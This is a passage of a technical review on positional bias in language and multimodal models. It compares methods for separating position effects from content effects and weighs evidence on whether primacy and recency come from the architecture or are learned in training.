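Another approach is to move the same content to different positions. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, did this with CLIP and similar models, which match captions to images. They divided long captions into six segments, kept one, and replaced the others with padding tokens, which contain no text. They then moved the remaining segment through all six positions and recorded how often the model ranked the correct image first.

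Comparing one segment across the six places shows the effect of position, and comparing different segments in the same place shows the effect of content. In Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer captions, every segment worked best at the beginning, wherever it had originally been. When the original first segment was at the beginning, the model found the correct image 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when it was at the end. That segment was also the most useful one in any given place, probably because people tend to put the main information first.

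Wu and Albreiki give two reasons for not shuffling the segments. First, a full caption may fill a model's limited input, leaving no room to move anything. Second, all the segments describe the image, so a shuffle would move several useful pieces at once, whereas only one passage contained the answer in the "lost in the middle" tests.

Padding could bias the test, because models like CLIP normally receive it only after the text. A segment at the beginning looks like an ordinary short caption, whereas one at the end follows a long stretch of padding. The researchers repeated the test with dummy Latin text as filler, and the beginning was still the best place, so padding is unlikely to fully explain the result.

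It may still have exaggerated some results. Moving the first segment two places cut the success rate from 66 to 6.5 per cent in TULIP, a related model with rotary encoding, but only from 58.2 to 48.5 per cent in Long-CLIP. The researchers attribute this contrast to the encoding, but the models also differ in size and training.

Images provide stronger evidence that position matters separately from content. When the researchers divided them into seven segments, five of the seven worked best at the two ends, even though the centre of a photograph is usually the most informative.

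They also retrained Long-CLIP on captions whose sentences were in random order. Moving the first segment from the beginning to the end then lowered the score by 19.9 points instead of 30.3, so about a third of this position effect depended on the usual order of the training captions.

None of these models predicts the next word. A researcher could adapt the test by placing "chess" at different distances before "board" with filler everywhere else. But this would remove the words that normally compete with "chess" or combine with it, so the result might not apply to real sentences.

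### Averaging hidden states

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and separate position from content in the model's vectors afterwards. Song and Zhong run many passages through a model and write the vector for passage $c$ at position $t$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

This is the same two-way split as for importance scores, with passages in place of words. The overall mean is $\mu$, the position part $\text{pos}_t$ comes from averaging over passages, and the passage part $\text{ctx}_c$ comes from averaging over positions. The residual is what remains.

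The passage part mostly reflects the topic, and information about the particular word at a position goes into the residual. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual isn't negligible and that they didn't study it thoroughly. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split but calls everything outside the position part "semantic". That label is too broad, because everything outside the position part also includes interactions between position and content.

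The position and passage parts separate more cleanly in some models than in others. If the two parts are perpendicular, a later layer can read one without the other. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors in the same direction, was about 0.05 in GPT-2 but between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2.

Song and Zhong also ran BLOOM on random tokens. The position part occupied about 10.4 dimensions, compared with 10.0 to 10.2 on ordinary text, and still formed a smooth curve, so its shape doesn't depend on meaningful text. This comparison doesn't show whether the position part stayed the same size, and neither does the evidence from importance profiles.

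The researchers left out the first token because it receives so much attention that it distorts the results. This is reasonable for studying the other positions, but it excludes the attention sink, one of the clearest position effects. To test whether later layers use the position part, researchers would have to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

### Splitting attention

A model computes its attention scores from these vectors, so the scores can be split too. If each vector is a position part plus everything else, here called content, comparing a query with a key gives four terms: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content. Song and Zhong found that the position-with-position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens in GPT-2, while the content-with-content term accounts for the matching of identical tokens in induction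 heads. This confirms that induction heads find earlier tokens by matching them rather than by attending to a fixed distance back.

In GPT-2's first layer, the input is simply a token vector plus a position vector, which is why attention there is roughly the product of a position factor $p_i$ and a content factor $f_i$, rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}$$

Six of the twelve heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer have nearly the same position factor, which declines exponentially over about 50 tokens. Three others attend mainly to the last five tokens, which helps to recognise words that the tokenizer has split up. Together, the six heads compute roughly a weighted list of the recent tokens, with little information about their exact order. Shuffling nearby words would change this list only slightly, so these heads may help to explain why the early-layer profiles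 hardly change in shuffled text. But their position factor declines too slowly to account for a steep rise over the last two words of a ten-word window, so the heads that attend to the last few tokens probably contribute more to recency in the early layers.

The two factors aren't fully independent, because each token's share of attention is divided by a sum over all the tokens. Suppose three tokens have position factors of 1, 2 and 4. If their content factors are all 1, they receive 14, 29 and 57 per cent of the attention. If the first token's content factor rises to 10, the shares become 62.5, 12.5 and 25 per cent. The last token loses more than half its share, although neither its position nor its content changed.

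This is a smaller problem for heads that spread their attention widely. *positional kernels of attention heads*, a post on the same kind of split, argues that the denominator is stable when the position factor is spread out and content has a weak effect. If a head weighted 50 independently drawn tokens equally, the random variation in the denominator would be about a seventh as large as for a single token.

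The approximation is less reliable after the first layer because earlier attention has already mixed position with content. The post assumes that each head has a fixed position vector for every key. Rotary encoding doesn't add such a vector to the token, so position and content are harder to separate this way in newer models.

### Does a head just attend one token back?

Some attention heads that seem to respond to meaning may respond only to position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". It measured how much each head attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. In Pythia-14M, a very small model with six layers, one head in layer 3 gave that word an average attention weight of 0.76.

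In all the original sentences, however, the clue came immediately before the noun. A head that always attended to the previous token would have scored just as well. The researchers therefore used three checks:

- **Subtraction.** They subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token in general. What remains is any extra attention to clues.
- **A longer gap.** They inserted a nearly meaningless phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", so the clue was no longer next to the noun.
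- **A different part of speech.** They used a verb or another noun as the clue, as in "swung the bat".

The first two checks gave different results for the head with the 0.76 score. At the end of training, it still attended more to clues than to previous tokens in general. But in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended mainly to "of", so its preference for clues depended on the clue being next to the noun. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly" across the gap, but it failed the subtraction check at the end of training. Neither head reliably handled clues of every part of speech. Several heads in the larger Pythia-410M still attended to the clue despite both the longer gap and the change in part of speech.

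Inserting a phrase also adds content. Some heads in Pythia-14M that had not attended to the clue in the original sentences began to attend to the "of" before the noun, perhaps because the word is so common. A better test would use several phrases of the same length that end in different words.

Rivière and Trott also tested whether these heads affect the model's interpretation by disabling them, which they did by setting the matrices that produce their queries and keys to zero. They measured how much of the variation in human judgements of word meaning the model's vectors explained. The vectors of the intact Pythia-14M explained only 15 per cent. Disabling the two candidate heads lowered this by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss averaged about 0.1 points across layers, and there was none in the best layer, which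 explained 52 per cent before any heads were disabled.

The heads whose attention was least tied to position had the smallest measurable effect when disabled. Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads, and others may do the same job. The test also used only the original sentences, where a head that attends to the previous token works well. Repeating it with the longer gap would be a fairer test of the heads that can find a distant clue.

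### Choosing a test

The right test depends on which effect a researcher wants to measure.

| Research question | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How far back does a layer use its input? | Swap one word and measure the change at each distance | Nearby words are also the most closely related |
| Do sentence boundaries matter as well as distance? | Compare swaps at equal distances within and across a boundary | Unrelated sentences exaggerate the effect |
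| Is the same information more useful in some places than others? | Move one segment through filler | The filler may be unfamiliar to the model |
| How much of a layer's activity is the same at a given position in every text? | Split the hidden states by averaging | A large position part may have little effect on the output |
| Which positions does a head favour regardless of the words? | Split its attention into position and content factors | The split is less reliable beyond the first layer |
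| Does a head follow a particular kind of word or a position? | Widen the gap, change the clue, then disable the head | Other heads may compensate |

A word swap would be the most useful check on the finding by Rahimi and colleagues. They could replace each of the ten words in each window in turn and record how much the logit of the actual next word changes. With five substitutes per position, the roughly 950 windows in "Pie Man" would need about 47,000 short runs, which take little compute with GPT-2. This would measure each input word's effect directly, without gradients. Repeating the test on the shuffled story would show whether the match between the two profiles depends on layer conductance.

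## Is a position effect that survives scrambling built in or learned?

Scrambling changes the text but not the model's weights. If training on ordinary text taught GPT-2 to give late positions more influence, it will probably do the same with a shuffled story. A position effect that survives scrambling could therefore be learned, or it could come from the architecture, the network design set before training.

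Papers on position bias often treat an effect that doesn't depend on meaning as if it must be architectural. The first version of Rahimi and colleagues' paper claimed an architectural origin for the profiles that correlated above 0.99. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, cite the scrambling result as one reason to think that position bias is architectural rather than semantic. But a learned tendency to favour late positions is neither architectural nor semantic.

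### Trained or untrained, natural or scrambled

To separate the explanations, researchers also need an untrained model with its random initial weights. The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Flat" means every position has about the same influence.

| Explanation | Untrained, natural text | Untrained, scrambled text | Trained, natural text | Trained, scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
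| Content of the text being read | flat | flat | bias | flat |
| Learned positional habit | flat | flat | bias | same bias |
| Architecture alone | bias | same bias | same bias | same bias |
| Architecture, reshaped by training | bias | same bias | different bias | same as trained, natural |

Rahimi and colleagues' results cover only the two columns for trained models. They count against the first row but fit the other three equally well.

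The column for an untrained model on scrambled text helps check whether word repetition affects the results. Before training, "chess" and "board" are unrelated random vectors, so their order shouldn't matter. But a word has the same random vector wherever it occurs, and natural text repeats words within short stretches more often than a shuffled story does, so repetition alone could make the two untrained results differ. A bias that appears in all four columns may come from the measure. For example, layer conductance gives the last position all the importance in the last layer of any model, trained or not.

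One set of random weights can favour a position by chance, so the untrained results should be averages over several.

### Why the causal mask favours early tokens

Information from an early token can reach the final position by more routes than information from a late one. In a two-layer transformer reading ten tokens, information from token 1 can reach the last position through any of the ten positions, while information from token 10 has only one route. With three layers, token 1 has 55 routes and token 10 still has one. This is why, as Wu and colleagues proved, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added.

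Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for the effect of masking alone in a long text, assuming that each position attends equally to itself and everything before it:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

Here $H$ is the number of layers and $x$ is the token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. A value of 1 means the token has an equal share of the influence. With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere, so there is no bias. With four layers, a token 1 per cent of the way into the text has a value of $(\ln 100)^3/6$, or about 16.3. A token in the middle has a value of $(\ln 2)^3/6$, or about 0.06, which is nearly 300 times smaller. At the end of the text, the value is zero.

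Masking alone therefore produces extreme primacy and no recency, roughly the opposite of what Rahimi and colleagues found in trained models.

### Residual connections and the last token

The formula leaves out residual connections. A layer in a real transformer adds its attention output to the vector it received instead of replacing it, so the final position always keeps some of the final token. A simple model of this has each layer keep a share $1-\alpha$ of the old vector and take a share $\alpha$ from attention.

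In the earlier example of three tokens and two layers of equal attention, the first, second and third tokens contributed about 61, 28 and 11 per cent of the vector at the third position. If each layer keeps half of the old vector, the contributions become 32, 24 and 44 per cent, which form a U-shape.

The same arithmetic applies to a ten-token window in a network with 12 layers, the depth of GPT-2 small. The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$, chosen for illustration, and gives each token's percentage share of the final position.

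| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 16.6 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 32.2 |

The last two positions have 37 per cent of the influence and the first two have 27 per cent. Rahimi and colleagues measured similar fractions in early layers, where the recency fraction is 30 to 40 per cent and the primacy fraction exceeds 25 per cent in two of the models. So a network that has learned nothing could produce fractions of that size.

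However, the recency effect in this table appears only at position 10, and position 9 has the lowest share of all. Herasimchyk and colleagues make a similar objection to Chowdhury's formula, which predicts a steady decline and a spike at the final position rather than a broad U-shape. If a model also gives extra weight to the eighth and ninth words, something other than masking and residual connections must be the cause.

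The size of the spike also depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the last two positions get 3 per cent of the influence and the first two get 73 per cent. The architecture allows both outcomes, and training can change $\alpha$.

### Does the theory fit trained models?

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this calculation on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They let $\alpha$ vary from layer to layer and measured it in each model as attention's share of the layer's output. Then they compared the predicted influence of each position with a gradient-based measurement. They measured the mismatch as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mismatch was 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections,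 0.60 with $\alpha$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured values.

Chowdhury objects that using this as evidence for architecture is partly circular, since the values of $\alpha$ come from trained models. The objection is fair, and the result for $\alpha = 1/2$ strengthens it, because including residual connections barely helps without the right learned balance.

How much else in the prediction is learned depends on the model. Five of the ten use ALiBi, a positional encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. For these, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the content part of every score to zero, so the only learned parameter was $\alpha$, one number per layer. The predictions were still good, with scores of 0.02 to 0.15 on the main text collection. This is the best evidence that a few structural features can account for a trained model's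 profile. The other five models use rotary encoding in some or all of their layers. For these, Herasimchyk and colleagues had to average attention patterns from the trained models, and those patterns include any positional biases the models had learned.

They also changed the strength of attention directly in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would rise or fall. The good fit is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but this doesn't show how the models came to have their values of $\alpha$.

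From the first training step, ALiBi penalises distance between tokens, but rotary encoding does not. Before training, queries and keys are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating them has no systematic effect on attention scores. Chowdhury confirmed this in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, where the profiles with and without rotary encoding had a rank correlation of 0.99. GPT-2's position vectors also start out random. None of Rahimi and colleagues' four models uses ALiBi, so any recency effect that comes from their positional encodings must be learned, even though the encodings are part of the architecture.

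### How training changes the profile

Chowdhury also compared Qwen2-0.5B before and after training, which shows what training adds. Chowdhury measured how much a slight change to each of 2,048 input tokens would change the output at the last position. With random weights, the profile had a primacy tail and a spike at the final token, and it matched the theory with a rank correlation of 0.99. The profile's highest point was about 100 times its lowest with random weights, and about 1,000 times its lowest in the fully trained model, averaged over 200 texts.

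Chowdhury correctly concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the low middle that the architecture creates, but training also made the middle ten times lower relative to the peak, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. Training also spread the spike at the final token back over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the text and added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model had peaks at the joins and the untrained model did not. Those peaks depend on content, since they mark a change of document.

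The results for the trained model are less certain because Chowdhury, to save computation, measured each token's effect on the sum of all the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this sum but not the probabilities, so a token can score high without affecting the prediction. This hardly matters in a random network, where all directions of change are much alike, but in a trained network the direction that shifts all logits equally may differ from the others. A better test would use the logit of the actual next token.

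Chowdhury also trained a fresh copy of the model for 100 steps and found that the middle never rose. This adds little evidence, because 100 steps of 2,048 tokens cover about 205,000 tokens from 50 documents, a tiny fraction of normal training.

### Position effects that models learn from a task

If recency is a habit, changing what the training text rewards should change the habit. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. A list of this kind is scrambled from the start. The researchers used three tasks from memory research:

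- In free recall, the model repeats the whole list in any order, so every position is equally useful.
- In running span, it repeats only the last *n* words, with *n* between 1 and 7.
- In the combined task, it does both.

Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything but tended to start with the first words of the list. Those trained on running span favoured the end. After training on the combined task, both GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped curve when they recalled the whole list. Llama still made almost no errors, though it tended to start at either end.

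The recency effect on running span mostly follows from the task itself, because the model never has to repeat the first 57 words. The combined task is more informative, because the request for the last few words changed how the GPT-2 models recalled the rest of the list. That kind of carry-over would let a habit learned from ordinary text affect predictions on scrambled text.

Primacy is harder to explain by the task, since free recall doesn't reward early words more than others. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right without a transformer's attention layers, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every token attend to the whole list, was about equally likely to start recall at any position in the list. The two networks differ in many other ways, but the contrast supports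 the view that primacy comes partly from processing text in one direction.

The researchers also disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks on the first token. In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first word but also fell along the rest of the list. Accuracy in running span did not change significantly. Switching off whole layers is imprecise, so as a check they disrupted attention to other positions instead. This caused only local damage, so the first token seems to have a special role.

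Wu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained small attention-only networks to find the match for an item among eight earlier ones and return its label. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight places, the trained networks did better when it was in an early place, and this advantage grew with the number of layers. The networks can't have learned the bias from the data, because the data had none. Training on unbiased data is arguably a better control than no training, because the network ends up with working attention instead of random weights.

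The researchers then put the match only in the first or last place during training. Two-layer networks with rotary or absolute encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the first place. These networks showed recency only when the training data rewarded it and the encoding could represent it.

### Recency in models with sliding windows

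Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, come closest to completing the four-way comparison. They studied hybrid models, which alternate sliding-window and global attention layers. Each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens in the sliding-window layers, and to everything before it in the global layers, which have no positional encoding. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has a related design. They asked how the global layers can distinguish near tokens from distant ones.

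Much of the answer lies in overlap. With a window of 64 tokens and roughly equal attention, the outputs at two neighbouring positions are averages that share 63 of their 64 tokens, so the vectors are very similar. At greater distances the overlap shrinks. In the simplest case, the similarity is

$$c(d) \approx 1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the positions and $w$ is the size of the window. For a window of 128 tokens, the similarity is 0.75 at a distance of 32 and zero from 128 on. Global attention can't provide such a clear signal in a long text. The averages at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99 per cent of their tokens, so they look almost the same as the averages at positions 999 and 1,000.

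In models with 120 and 350 million parameters, the vectors showed this recency pattern before training. It strengthened with training and was stronger in deeper layers. But the attention scores in the global layers hardly depended on distance at first, because random query and key matrices can't use the similarity between nearby vectors. The models learned to use it early in training. So the architecture provided information about distance, and the global layers learned to use that information during training.

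Nearby vectors in natural text could be similar because the words are related in meaning, so Dawes and colleagues repeated the analysis with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. As with natural text, the recency pattern was present before training and stronger afterwards.

On natural text, smaller windows gave stronger recency in the vectors, as the overlap argument predicts. On random tokens, the same trend held for models without positional encoding in their windows but was unclear for models with rotary encoding there. Dawes and colleagues think random tokens probably alter how the model has learned to use the rotary encoding. If so, the unfamiliar input disturbed the position effect itself, which is a risk of any scrambled control. The transfer to the attention scores was also less consistent on random tokens than on natural text.

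These results measure how similar the vectors at two positions are, not how much a token influences the prediction. They also depend on the sliding windows. GPT-2 attends to its whole context in every layer, so sliding windows can't be the source of its recency effect.

### Why untrained models seem to disagree

Skrill and Norman-Haignere used word swaps to test an untrained GPT-2, found flat integration windows, and concluded that GPT-2's integration windows come from training. Chowdhury found a strong position bias in an untrained GPT-2 and concluded that the bias exists before training.

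| Study | Untrained model | What it measures | Includes the effect on the output? | Result before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skrill and Norman-Haignere | GPT-2 small | Change in single units after a word swap, by distance | no | flat, apart from a peak at distance zero |
| Chowdhury | Qwen2-0.5B, GPT-2 small and medium | Gradient of the final logits, by position | yes | primacy, and a spike at the last token |
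| Dawes and colleagues | Hybrids with 120 and 350 million parameters | Similarity of vectors, by distance | no | nearby vectors more similar |
| Dawes and colleagues | The same hybrids | Attention scores in global layers, by distance | no | little effect of distance |

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies measure influence. Skrill and Norman-Haignere sort influence by distance and average it over many places in the text. The effect of changing the first word counts towards distance 5 when they measure it at the sixth word, and towards distance 500 when they measure it at the 501st. An advantage for the first word is therefore spread over every distance and can't show up as primacy. Chowdhury measures only from the last position, where each distance corresponds to a single word position, so primacy is easy to see.

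The scale also affects how the results look. Skrill and Norman-Haignere divide each window by its value at distance zero, which is large because the residual connection carries the changed word forward directly. This makes the values at all other distances look like a low, flat line. Chowdhury uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a hundredfold difference between two small values easy to see.

A peak at distance zero followed by a flat line is about what the residual connection should produce, and Chowdhury's spike at the last token is probably the same effect. Both studies found that training spreads the effect out. In the trained GPT-2, a word's influence declines gradually over the following words, and in the trained Qwen2, the spike extends back over the last part of the text. The extra influence of the very last token is therefore probably built in, while that of the several tokens before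 it is probably learned.

Differences in the random weights may account for some of what remains. Chowdhury drew them from a Gaussian distribution, and their size determines $\alpha$, the contribution of attention to each layer. In the earlier example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 removed most of the recency in a ten-token window. Two untrained copies of GPT-2 could therefore have different profiles just because one started with larger weights, so a study of untrained models should try several weight scales.

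Tracing influence to the output matters most for primacy. Chowdhury's method includes every layer up to the logits, so it provides the best evidence of the three that an untrained model's output depends more on early tokens than on middle ones.

### Completing the comparison for layer conductance

None of these measures is layer conductance, so they can't show where Rahimi and colleagues' profiles come from. The direct test would be to give GPT-2 several sets of random weights and compute its profiles for "Pie Man" and the shuffled copy. Dividing the scores in each context by their sum, as the method now does, is unreliable in a random network because positive and negative scores will often nearly cancel. Averaging the absolute scores first and then dividing would avoid this, but the researchers would have to do the same for the trained model to compare the two.

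The paper's existing data could partly answer this question. The recency fraction combines positions 9 and 10, so it can't distinguish a spike at the last word from a gradual rise. If position 9 is no more important than position 8 in the early layers, even in the shuffled story, residual connections may be enough to explain the recency there. A steady rise over positions 7, 8 and 9 in the shuffled story would be good evidence of a learned position effect, because neither the causal mask nor the residual connections would produce it, and the shuffle has removed most of the ties between those words and the target.
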